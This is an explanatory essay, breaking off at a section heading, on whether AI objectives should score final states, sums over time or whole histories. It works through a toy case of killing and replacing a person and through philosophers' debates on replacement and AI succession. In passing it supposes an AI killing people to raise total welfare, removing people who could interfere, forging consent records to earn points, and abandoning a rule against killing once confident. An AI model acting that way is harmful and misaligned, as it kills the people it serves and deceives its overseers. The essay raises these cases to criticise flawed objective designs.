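# Should AI objectives score whole trajectories or only end states?

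## What an objective can score: end states, running totals and histories

An *objective* is a rule that scores or ranks what an AI system could bring about. Designers use objectives to train systems and to steer their planning. When planning, the system looks for the course of action with the highest expected score. A chess program's objective can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the score depends only on the final position. A delivery robot's objective might add the parcels delivered each hour and subtract the fuel burned. Two robots could then finish the day in the same depot with the same empty van but earn different scores.

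The choice between these patterns becomes an ethical one when the system can affect who lives and how well. An objective that scores only the end state can give a higher score to killing people and replacing them with happier ones than to letting them live. Scoring the whole course of events doesn't always prevent this, because it can be done by several different rules, and some of them also score the killing higher. Distinguishing these rules requires a few terms from machine learning and one from ethics.

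A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, as detailed as the designer makes it. It might give the number of people alive, their names, or their medical records, and an objective cannot depend on anything the description leaves out. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$. The world starts in $s_0$, the system takes action $a_0$, the world moves to $s_1$, and so on. The *history* is the part of the trajectory that has already happened. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective in much the same vocabulary, except that its trajectories never end.

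*Welfare* is how well a life, or part of it, goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of and whether a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in its moments. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* compares a life that improves, from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement, with one that gets worse. Velleman argues that the two can contain equal sums of momentary well-being without being equally good. An example in which each person's welfare stays the same from year to year avoids this dispute.

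### Ann and Bea

An AI looks after a very small world for four years. There is room in it for one person at a time.

| Route | Year 1 | Year 2 | What happens next | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann, 10 | Ann, 10 | Ann lives on | Ann, 10 | Ann, 10 |
| B | Ann, 10 | Ann, 10 | The AI painlessly kills Ann | Bea, 11 | Bea, 11 |
| C | Ann, 10 | Ann, 10 | Ann dies of an illness nobody could prevent | Bea, 11 | Bea, 11 |

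The numbers are welfare per year. Bea is a new person who would not otherwise exist. Nobody is around to grieve or be frightened, and Ann suspects nothing, so the usual side effects of murder do not affect the numbers.

The AI can choose between A and B. C is not a third option, because in the world where C happens, the illness has already made A impossible. C is useful for checking what an objective records. An objective that must give B and C the same score cannot account for the killing.

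An objective can take five forms. The table below gives the formula for each and, where the form yields a number, the scores of the three routes. The charge of 5 and the rule about credit are examples, and a designer could choose others.

| Form | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | $U(s_T)$ | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Sum over moments | $\sum_t w(s_t)$ | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Sum over steps, with a charge of 5 for a killing | $\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | 40 | 37 | 42 |
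| Function of the whole history, with no credit for a life that a killing made room for | $U(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T)$ | 40 | 20 | 42 |
| Option-dependent ranking | $x \succeq_M y$ | varies | varies | varies |

### The final state and the sum over moments

An end-state objective applies some function $U$ only to the final state. If $U$ is welfare in the final year, A scores 10 and B scores 11, so an AI with this objective kills Ann. The final state might still contain traces of what happened to her, such as a grave, but only if the designer's description of states is detailed enough to include them.

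An objective that covers the whole trajectory by adding up the welfare in every year still ranks B above A. If $w(s_t)$ is the welfare in year $t$, A totals 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 and B totals 10 + 10 + 11 + 11 = 42. This sum is *path-dependent*, meaning that it can give different scores to two trajectories that end in the same state. For example, if Ann's first year on route B had been 5 instead of 10, B would end in the same state but score 37.

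Discounting, which gives later years less weight, does not help Ann either. B has the same welfare as A in years one and two and higher welfare in years three and four, so B ranks above A under any set of positive weights. B and C have the same welfare figures in every year, so any formula that uses only those figures must give them the same score.

The philosopher John Broome has studied the general property behind this result, which he calls separability of times. Write $w_{it}$ for the welfare of person $i$ at time $t$, with a special mark where that person does not exist. Broome, in *Population, separability, and discounting*, counts a valuation $V$ as separable by times if it has the form

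$$V = v\big(g_1(w_{11}, w_{21}, \dots),\; g_2(w_{12}, w_{22}, \dots),\; \dots\big).$$

Each $g_t$ gives the value of the world at time $t$, independently of what happens at other times, and $v$ combines these values into one, in the simplest case by adding them. Broome tests this separability on two imaginary populations. Everybody lives for two years in the first and four years in the second, but births and deaths are timed so that both populations always have exactly two people alive, at the same constant welfare. Because the populations are identical at every moment, every separable valuation must assign them equal value, although most people think the population with longer lives is better.

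Broome explains in *The value of living longer* that, on a separable view, a death followed by the appearance of a new person with the same welfare is just as good as the first person living on. Bea would therefore tie with Ann at a welfare of 10, with 40 each, and her extra point only breaks the tie. Broome thinks this is implausible enough to reject the view, but grants that a hard-headed defender could accept this implication.

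The best-known ethical theory with this structure is *total utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that yields the greatest sum of welfare. Gustaf Arrhenius's *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) applies its hedonistic version, which counts only pleasures and pains, to a choice between longer lives and replacement, and finds the two equally good when total welfare is the same. Amartya Sen split utilitarianism into three parts, which Qizilbash's *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach* (2021) sets out. Act-consequentialism judges an act by the resulting state of affairs. Welfarism judges states of affairs only by the welfare of the individuals in them. Sum-ranking compares collections of welfare by their totals. The theory's two problems with Ann come from different parts, since welfarism makes B and C indistinguishable and sum-ranking puts B two points ahead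 of A. Replacing the sum with another function of the yearly welfare figures could change the ranking of A and B, but it would leave B and C tied.

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so the comparison starts with each person instead of the years. Ann gets 40 years in A and 20 in B, so B is worse for Ann, whatever Bea gets.

### Charging for a killing

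Events happen between moments. No single year in route B contains Ann's death, since she is alive throughout year two and absent throughout year three. To score the death directly, an objective has to look at a *step*: a state, the action taken there and the state that follows, usually written $(s, a, s')$. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives each step a number, and the score of the trajectory is the sum

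$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor (the Ann and Bea figures set it to 1). A reward of this kind is a *Markov reward*, because it depends only on the latest step. As Subramani and colleagues note, most algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, require the designer to state the objective this way.

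Suppose each step scores the welfare of the year it leads into, minus a penalty $K$ if the action kills somebody. Route B then scores 42 − $K$. Any penalty above 2 puts it below A, and a penalty of 5 brings it to 37. Route C involves no killing and still scores 42, so the sum over steps distinguishes B from C, which the sum over moments could not do.

A designer could instead penalize any step that starts with Ann alive and ends with her dead, whatever the action. Under that rule B and C both lose $K$ and tie again at 42 − $K$. The AI then has the same reason to prevent a fatal illness as to refrain from killing. An objective can penalize killing in particular only if the description of the action shows that it was a killing, which is hard if the action is recorded as a string of motor commands.

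A large enough gain in welfare can also outweigh a fixed charge. Suppose Bea lives for $n$ years at 11 where Ann would have lived for $n$ more years at 10. B gains one point a year on A, so with a charge of 5 it overtakes A once $n$ exceeds 5. Discounting does help here, because it caps the total gain. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, a one-point yearly advantage that lasts forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points at the time of the killing, so a charge above 100 would always outweigh it. But if Bea's welfare were 20 a year, the cap would rise to 1,000, so a designer who picks the charge in advance has to guess how happy the replacements could be.

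### Scoring the whole history

The most general kind of score is any function $U(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ from trajectories to real numbers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this kind of score in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally capable agent. The standard AIXI maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Their version can assign a utility to each possible history of actions and observations, with the discounted sum as a special case.

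This freedom adds *history-dependence*, which means scoring a step partly by what happened before it. Suppose a rule counts Bea's years in full if Ann died of an illness, but not at all if somebody killed Ann to make room for Bea. In the step from year three to year four in both routes B and C, Bea is alive, the AI does nothing in particular, and Bea is alive the next year at 11. The state, action and next state are the same, so a Markov reward has to give the step the same number in both routes. The history-dependent rule gives it 11 in C and 0 in B.

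Path-dependence is a much weaker property. The sum over moments and the sum over steps are both path-dependent, yet both are *running totals*, which score each moment or step separately. So we learn very little about whether Ann is safe from knowing that an objective is path-dependent.

The no-credit rule has one clear advantage over the one-off charge. It holds B at 20 however long or happily Bea lives, so no replacement can be good enough to outweigh killing Ann. Its serious defect is that once the AI has killed Ann, nothing that happens to Bea can change the score, so the objective gives the AI no reason to look after her. The one-off charge does give the AI a reason, because every later year of Bea's welfare still counts.

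Arbitrary functions of trajectories are also generally intractable to optimise, according to Subramani and colleagues. Whether an objective counts as history-dependent depends on how the state is described. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, observes that for a decision maker whose tastes depend on the past, the relevant state may be the entire history, though a summary is often enough. When a summary is enough, a designer can add it to the state and express the objective as a running total. One way to do this is with a reward machine, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines as a finite-state summary of the reward-relevant history. In Ann's world, adding one entry to the state, "the present occupant owes her place to a killing", would be enough.

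### Rankings that depend on the options

All the forms so far give a trajectory the same score whatever else the AI could have done. In an *option-dependent* ranking, how two outcomes compare can depend on which other options are available. The notation $x \succeq_M y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ when $M$ is the set of available options, and the same pair can be ranked differently under a different $M$. For example, a polite guest takes an apple when the basket holds two but takes nothing when it holds one, although "this apple" and "no apple" are available both times.

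A rule could credit Bea's years only if Ann could not have lived on. Suppose the only options are that Ann dies after year two and Bea follows, or that Ann dies after year two and nobody follows. The rule scores these outcomes 42 and 20. If route A, in which Ann lives on, is also available, the rule no longer credits Bea's 22 points, so both outcomes score 20. A function of the trajectory alone could not change the first outcome's score in this way, because its trajectory is the same whether or not route A is available.

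### Nozick's historical principles

Philosophers and economists drew similar distinctions decades ago in arguments about property and choice. Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, asks what makes it just that some people own more than others. On a *current time-slice* principle, the answer depends only on how goods are distributed at a given moment. If I have ten and you have five, and then we swap, the distribution has the same profile, so it is equally just. Nozick instead defends a *historical* principle, which depends on how the holdings came about. On his version, people are entitled to what they acquired justly from nature or received by legitimate transfer from someone who was entitled to it.

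Nozick then argues that summing over moments does not avoid his objection. A utilitarian or an egalitarian might look at a whole series of tables, perhaps giving someone more now because she had less before. "Nothing is changed", Nozick writes, and he classes principles that judge the series with those that judge a single table, as *end-result* or *end-state* principles. His "end-state" is thus wider than the end-state objective $U(s_T)$, because it also covers sums of welfare over time. His reason is that a series of tables reflects the past only "unrecoverably", since different events can produce the same figures, as they do in B and C. Nozick's own example is a thief whose victims might have given him the goods as presents. That possibility does not entitle him to the loot, just as the possibility that Ann could have died of an illness does not excuse her killer.

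Adding detail to the tables is not enough to make a principle historical. Nozick imagines a rule that distributes goods by IQ. The rule uses information that a bare table of holdings lacks, but it doesn't depend on anything anyone did. Similarly, an objective whose states include Ann's and Bea's names uses more information than one whose states contain only welfare figures, but its score may still not depend on how one name replaced the other.

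Nozick's theory comes close to a sum over steps, because it tests each transfer in turn: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." But if the state is only a table of holdings, the theory still depends on history. When one man hands another a watch, the table shows the same change whether he bought the watch or stole it, yet the recipient has a right to it only if the giver bought it. Adding a register of titles would put the missing history into the state. Nozick also sees that a theory in which past injustice can taint holdings must say what to do after an injustice, so he adds a principle of rectification, though he leaves its details open. The no-credit rule for Bea has no such principle, which is why following it means abandoning her. Nozick's theory also gives only a test that a distribution passes or fails, so anyone who wants an AI to maximise something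 must still decide how much a failure should count against the score.

### Sen's comprehensive outcomes

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) keeps the idea of maximising but changes what goes into an outcome. A *culmination outcome* is the final result alone, while a *comprehensive outcome* includes the process that led to it. Sen argues that preferences may be sensitive to that process, including who makes the choice. His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but who will not rush to take it herself. Both routes would put her in the best chair, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ and she can rank them without inconsistency.

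Qizilbash reports a more serious example from Sen, which compares a person who is ill-nourished because she is fasting with one who is starving through no choice of her own. Their bodies may be in the same condition. They differ partly in the options they had, since a person can fast only if she has food she could eat. The description of a comprehensive outcome can therefore also include the alternatives that were available. The option-dependent ranking of Ann's and Bea's lives then becomes an ordinary ranking of longer descriptions.

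Nozick contrasts history with outcomes, while Sen includes history in them. Qizilbash concludes that whether a view considers only outcomes, and so counts as consequentialist in one standard sense, depends on how one describes the outcomes. What it means for an AI to "only care about results" likewise depends on how one describes the results. B and C both end with Bea alive at 11, but one of them contains a killing, which is part of the result only if results are comprehensive rather than culminations.

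Sen's remark about the identity of the chooser points to a detail that the penalty for killing left vague, namely whose killings count. Two objectives can both score steps and penalise killing but favour opposite actions because they differ on this detail. Suppose two strangers will each commit a murder unless the AI kills Ann. An objective that penalises killings by anyone counts one killing if the AI kills Ann and two if it doesn't, so it favours killing her. An objective that penalises only the AI's own killings counts one if it kills Ann and none if it doesn't, so it favours leaving her alive.

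## How scoring outcomes can permit killing and replacing people

The reasoning that favours Bea in Ann's one-person world also applies to a whole planet. Philosophers call the large version the *replacement argument*. It holds that a utilitarian has no grounds for objecting if somebody painlessly kills everyone alive, as long as equally happy people who would not otherwise have existed take their place. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, described this argument as one of two reasons why many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism. (The other was the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one.)

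It has five premises:

1. An act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to a greater sum of welfare.
2. The welfare of people who exist only because of the act counts as much as anyone else's.
3. A death matters only because of the welfare it removes, so a painless killing that nobody sees coming costs whatever welfare the victims still had ahead of them.
4. Killing everyone would make room for new people with at least that much welfare.
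5. No other available act would do better still.

It follows that killing and replacing everyone is right if the replacements would have at least as much welfare. As with Ann and Bea, killing is permitted but not required if welfare would be equal, and required if it would be any higher.

The first three premises are total utilitarianism, and the last two describe a situation. The fifth is easy to overlook, but the argument needs scarcity, because a utilitarian with spare room should keep the existing people and add the new ones. Earth is crowded, but the solar system is one of more than a hundred billion star systems in the Milky Way, so a galactic civilisation would lose almost nothing by leaving it to its present inhabitants. An AI that maximises total welfare would still take it if it could put it to better use, because even a small gain raises the total.

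*Against Animal Replaceability* disputes an unstated step in the fourth premise. A new animal's life can make up for a killing only if that life is a consequence of the killing. But a farmer who slaughters one cow and then breeds another has performed two acts, and the paper argues that the consequences of a sequence of acts are not consequences of any single act in it. On this view, the new cow's life does not offset the killing. This might work as a rule for judging acts one at a time, but it does little to restrain an AI that compares whole plans, because "kill, then create" is one plan and gets one total. Even a reinforcement learning system that picks one action at a time usually rates each action by all the reward it expects afterwards, including reward from its later actions, so Bea's years would count towards the value of killing Ann.

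### Knutsson's comparison with destroying the world

Much of the earlier debate concerned smaller cases. Peter Singer asked which beings are replaceable, and Pluhar (1990), in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights*, discussed the apparent licence to kill innocents as it relates to farm and laboratory animals. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, observes that since 1984 academics have barely mentioned replacing everybody. Meanwhile, they kept repeating a similar objection to *negative utilitarianism*, a rival theory on which the only goal is to minimise suffering. Painlessly killing everyone would prevent all their future suffering, so negative utilitarianism seems to recommend it. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering.

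Knutsson replies with two cases. In *Suboptimal Earth*, an agent has the power to wipe out humanity, or every creature on the planet that can feel, and to put sentient machines, brains in vats or genetically modified beings in their place. This would increase the future sum of welfare, though possibly only slightly. In *Suboptimal Paradise*, the world already contains no suffering, but replacements would have a little more total welfare. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. The second case is worse for the theory because the killing would not spare anyone from suffering.

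The two theories can also disagree about whether to kill and replace a population. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while its replacements would have 300 and 60. A traditional utilitarian should replace the population because the net sum rises from 80 to 240, but a negative utilitarian should not, because suffering triples. Under negative utilitarianism, killing everyone without replacing them would be better than either option, if that were possible. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Extra happiness for beings who don't yet exist seems to him a much weaker justification.

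The argument's persuasiveness depends partly on Knutsson's doubt that positive welfare exists at all, which few people share. Someone who thinks joy is as real as pain will find the excuse less weak. But Knutsson's conclusion doesn't depend on this doubt. He claims only that arguments about killing everyone count at least as much against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, and the two cases are enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

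### Utilitarian replies, and what an AI's power does to them

Utilitarians have spent decades replying to smaller examples, such as the doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy one and using her organs. Knutsson applies their replies to the killing of everyone and finds that none works better for traditional utilitarians than for negative ones. For an AI's objective, it matters more whether the replies still work when nobody can resist the killer.

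Some utilitarians, following J. J. C. Smart, accept the verdict. They can say that refusing the swap prevents better lives, and that we overlook this loss because the people who would have lived them cannot complain. They can add that our horror is unreliable. In a section he cut before publication, Knutsson (2017) reports such an argument from the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks the doctor should kill the patient if there are no bad side effects. Tännsjö argues that evolution made us emotionally reluctant to kill at close quarters with physical force, but that whether a killing involves physical force is morally irrelevant.

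That explanation doesn't work well for replacement. Suboptimal Paradise would still seem appalling to most people even if the AI killed painlessly and from a distance. Our failure to imagine billions of happy successors can't explain the objection either, because the case of Ann and Bea provokes it with two people and one extra point a year. The AI's power doesn't weaken the reply, which never depended on killing being difficult, but a designer who accepts the reply is in effect agreeing to the killing in advance.

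A more popular reply, which Knutsson traces to T. L. S. Sprigge and R. M. Hare, is that killing is almost never the best option in real life. Murder terrifies the survivors and provokes retaliation. Forecasts can be wrong, and killing a population cannot be undone if its successors turn out badly. An agent also has strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who have other values. Knutsson grants that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best by utilitarian standards, since a botched attempt could lose an enormous amount of welfare.

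A small calculation shows what this reply depends on. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 if everyone lives, a successful replacement is worth 101, and a failed one leaves nothing. If the plan succeeds with probability $p$ and has no side effects, killing has the higher expected value when

$$101p > 100, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.990.$$

A human conspirator would never be that confident. But if the replacements are worth 200, the threshold for $p$ falls to one half. A more capable AI would also have a higher $p$ and could wait until $p$ passed the threshold.

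The reply's appeal to side effects also gets weaker as more people are killed, because killing one person frightens the neighbours, but killing everyone at once leaves no one to frighten. An AI also doesn't need to compromise with people who have no power over it. Knutsson lists several reasons why an AI with roughly utilitarian values might kill everyone. It might use up resources that people need while it pursues much larger goals, turn their bodies into raw material, or remove them because they could interfere.

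Even an AI that controlled Earth might have two reasons not to kill people and replace them. First, it might be unsure whether the successors it would replace them with feel anything. But if it is 90 percent confident that they do, they need only about 11 percent more welfare than the people they replace to make up for the doubt, because 1 / 0.9 is roughly 1.11. Second, in one branch of decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose elsewhere. In a very large universe, deciding to kill a population might be evidence that many distant agents will do things the AI would hate. If people relied on this second reason for protection, their survival would depend on what an AI believes about cosmology and decision theory.

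Hare's other reply is that good utilitarians train themselves to follow rules such as "do not kill" instead of calculating case by case, because people who calculate make self-serving mistakes and lose other people's trust. They still accept the utilitarian standard of rightness. This argument has some force for AI too, because an AI's estimates of welfare will contain errors, and a planner that searches for the highest estimate will tend to choose plans whose welfare it has overestimated. Utilitarians therefore have a good reason to forbid AI from killing at all.

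Knutsson has three answers. First, the killing could still be right by the utilitarian standard, whatever rules people follow. Second, the best dispositions differ from person to person, and it might be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. Third, if calculating is ever appropriate, it is when the stakes are this high. A very powerful AI resembles the dictator more than the ordinary citizen. If the AI follows a rule against killing only as a strategy for scoring well on an end-state objective, it will drop the rule once it trusts its calculations enough. If the designer writes the rule into the objective, the AI can keep following it, but then the objective scores actions as well as the final state.

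### The case for stepping aside

Some people think that better successors should replace humanity, and several of them explicitly rule out killing. The most careful argument is Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and bodily decline.

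Shiller starts from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more, even if our choice affects who will exist. For example, it is wrong to heat the planet for profit, even though many of the people who suffer from it will owe their existence to our decision. He then moves to the *Future Beneficence Principle*, which holds that we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations when we can do so by giving up comparatively little. If our choices determine which individuals exist, a duty not to make the future worse cannot protect particular individuals. It must be a duty not to choose a lower level of welfare over a higher one, and Shiller sees no good way to accept that while denying that we have a reason to choose the higher level.

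Shiller argues that resources are scarce, and that the land, energy and raw materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones. He concludes that the "good and decent thing" is for our children to be artificial and for our species to end. If imperfection gives human lives their depth, he says, designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them. He thinks starting afresh would probably be easier than perfecting humans through medicine, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If humans are valuable for the sake of diversity, he thinks a token number in small communities would be enough.

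Shiller rules out force and suicide, and instead has in mind generational replacement, or a gradual petering out in which each human generation is much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether we are obliged to do this, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people have natural children anyway. But the ban on force does not follow securely from his Future Beneficence Principle. The principle applies when present people lose *comparatively* little, and if the successors could flourish for a billion years, even the death of everyone now alive would be a comparatively small loss. The ban needs separate support, perhaps from a right not to be killed. An AI whose only objective was the Future Beneficence Principle would have no such separate reason to avoid killing.

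Tännsjö takes a similar view with more enthusiasm. In a 2016 newspaper article, which Knutsson translates from Swedish, he argues that it is good for the old to make way for new generations who see the world with fresh eyes. He says we should also step down for wiser and more peaceful beings who live far better lives, if we could replace humans with them. He expects genetically improved people first and artificial intelligences later, and pictures a starry sky in which each light "is a blissful robot". Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö endorses killing people to bring this about, and thinks Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. The analogy with generations supports only that kind of replacement, because children usually replace their parents without killing them.

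Dietrich argues more bluntly in *After The Humans Are Gone* that the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth would be to build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. Some prominent AI researchers have also welcomed succession. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's hope that "the children of our minds" will flourish, and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton's statement that we should not resist succession even though AIs may "displace us from existence". In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by denying that there is "anything sacred about human DNA", but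 one can agree with that and still object to killing people.

### The successor debate in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

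People also argue for succession outside that room. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records four speakers who argue that AI could carry Earth-origin life beyond Earth, where fragile biological humans might not survive. Five speakers argue that superintelligent AI would solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. These numbers are too small to show how common the views are. In the second argument, AI is valuable because it keeps humans alive, which gives no reason to replace them. Shapiro, who used to favour succession, rejects it in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) but still finds the case compelling, partly because nothing physical guarantees that humans will always be superior to machines. That is a reason to expect machines to surpass us, but concluding that they should take our place requires a further premise,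 something like the second one in the replacement argument.

Opponents usually reject the idea that a better being is entitled to take someone else's place. *why i am not a successionist* defends a preference for one's own kind by comparing it to love of family, since hardly anyone would sterilise or kill their relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. This is a good comparison because the replacements are assumed to be better. It is less clear how far such a preference extends, and Shiller would class it with biases in favour of one's own race or sex. *Eigenism* (2026) reads utilitarianism as implying that humanity should replace itself with digital minds that are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy. It objects that new minds come to matter to a community as they become part of it, and that creating more of them doesn't achieve this.

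By late 2026 there was a related dispute about *handover*, which means giving an AI ultimate control over the future. Handover differs from replacement because people could survive it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it leaves little room for human self-determination. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just rejected handover, but Williams argues that his writing suggests otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes it, but considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. An objective that adds up welfare can't help settle this dispute, because it gives the same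 score to a population that governs itself and to an equally happy one that doesn't.

### Three routes to one end state

An artificial population can replace a human one without any killing. Suppose a thousand people live at a welfare of 10 a year and each has fifty years left. Three routes lead to the same end state, in which a thousand artificial beings live at 11 a year after a hundred years. On the first route, an AI painlessly kills everyone at the start and immediately builds the artificial beings. On the second, people freely decide not to have children, and the artificial beings take their places after they have lived out their lives. On the third, people gradually replace their biological parts with artificial ones, and their welfare rises steadily from 10 to 11 over the first fifty years.

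| Route | Average welfare, years 1–50 | Welfare, years 51–100 | Total over 100 years | Final year | Lives cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 11 | 11 | 1,100,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Voluntary childlessness | 10 | 11 | 1,050,000 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Gradual self-modification | 10.5 | 11 | 1,075,000 | 11,000 | 0 |

The second and third columns give welfare per being per year, while the total and final-year figures are for the whole population. An end-state objective that scores welfare in the final year ranks all three routes equally. Summing welfare over all moments does worse, ranking killing first because killing brings in the happier population fifty years sooner. So an AI that maximised total welfare would not choose Shiller's patient version if it could safely carry out the quick one. With these numbers, subtracting more than 50 points per killing would move killing to last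 place.

None of these columns records whether anybody agreed. If an AI talked everyone into not having children, the figures for births, deaths and welfare could be the same whether it used honest arguments or lies. A more detailed final state might contain traces of consent, such as signed declarations or successors who remember a vote. But everyone who could have signed would be dead by then, and an AI that earned points for the declarations could forge them, or build successors with false memories of the vote, and score just as well as an AI that had really asked.

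A sum over steps can do better because it can penalise sterilising someone who has not agreed, provided that the state records agreement. But whether someone agreed freely depends on what the AI told them beforehand, so the objective needs the history or an honest summary of it. *Against population ethics* makes a broader version of this point. It asks how a world came about, and whether individuals were pursuing good goals under institutions that respect their rights, instead of ranking worlds. A commenter replied that people do care about the path, so utilitarians should count that too. But if they do this by subtracting people's distress at a bad path, an AI can avoid the penalty by killing people before they find out.

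Whether people consent to being replaced is also a separate question from whether anyone is killed, since people can agree to die and a government can force people to remain childless. A majority cannot consent for everyone else. One community that keeps having children is enough to prevent extinction, so if people do have Shiller's right to reproductive autonomy, the human species might well continue whatever most people decide. However the replacement happens, the successors have no say in whether they come into existence.

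Self-modification is a harder case because it may not replace anyone. If each modified person is the same person throughout, a thousand people have changed a great deal, but none has been replaced. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026), which deals mainly with AI systems that developers copy or retrain, argues that structure alone does not settle such cases. A later system may keep an earlier one's records and dispositions without counting as its continuation, and a large change does not prove that the earlier one has ceased to exist. An end-state objective avoids the question only because its score does not depend on who anyone used to be.

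Gradual change does let people consent repeatedly. They can try a small modification and stop if they don't like it. If an AI made all the changes overnight, the final population could be the same, but nobody would have had the chance to turn back. Perhaps for this reason, *why i am not a successionist* accepts an extremely gradual version of human improvement but rejects succession. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes a similar mix of views in the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, said yes, and then called for technology to transform people radically.

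In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the distinction between transforming ourselves and building new successors conceals what the two plans share. Someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace everybody else, but Torres finds it implausible that posthumans would keep ordinary humans around for long, because those humans would be using resources that the posthumans could use. This prediction may be too confident, since posthumans might care about their relatives. Still, the people most at risk if we transform ourselves are those who decline to change. Other people's consent does not cover them, and an objective that scores only the final population gives the same score whether or not they lived out their lives.

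## Counting welfare by whole lives instead of by moments

A sum over years does not reflect that Ann's life in route B is half as long as it could have been. The simplest fix is to add up the welfare within each life first and then combine the lives. Route A then contains one life worth 40, and route B contains two, Ann's worth 20 and Bea's worth 22. Adding the two lives together still gives route B a total of 42, so the designer has to combine lives by some other rule.

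The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have studied such rules since the 1980s and 1990s. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (2005), they call the use of lifetime welfare "essential" for avoiding counterintuitive advice about ending lives. Their rules score a list $(u_1, \dots, u_n)$ of lifetime welfare totals, one for each person who ever lives. The list doesn't identify whose total is whose, so swapping two people's totals doesn't change the score.

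### A charge for every life

*Critical-level utilitarianism*, which Blackorby and Donaldson proposed in 1984 and Broome later defended, subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from each life before adding:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - c).$$

The critical level $c$ is the lifetime welfare at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. Total utilitarianism sets it at zero. If $c$ is positive, adding a life worth living can still lower the score.

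Route A now scores 40 − $c$, and route B scores (20 − $c$) + (22 − $c$) = 42 − 2$c$, so A scores higher only if $c$ exceeds 2. At $c$ = 5, A scores 35 and B scores 32, so Ann lives. But if Bea's welfare rises above 12.5 a year, her life totals more than 25 and route B scores higher again. In general, killing Ann scores higher whenever $b > r + c$, where $r$ is the welfare Ann would still have had and $b$ is the total welfare in Bea's life.

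This margin doesn't grow with the length of the lives, so if both women had enough years ahead, Bea's extra point a year would outweigh it, just as it outweighed the one-off penalty for a killing. Unlike that penalty, the critical level applies whenever Bea is created, however Ann died, so routes B and C both score 32. Once an illness has killed Ann, the AI still has reason to create Bea, because her 22 points exceed the deduction of 5.

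Blackorby and colleagues also allow a version that gives priority to the worst off by applying to each total a function that rises more slowly as welfare increases. This makes Ann's position worse. With square roots, the single life in route A counts for 6.3 and the two in route B for 4.5 + 4.7 = 9.2, because a unit of welfare counts for more in a short life than in a long one. The same function applies to the critical level, which would have to exceed about 8 before it is transformed to save Ann. So making the objective more egalitarian between lives can also make it favor replacement more.

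### Arrhenius's cases against critical levels

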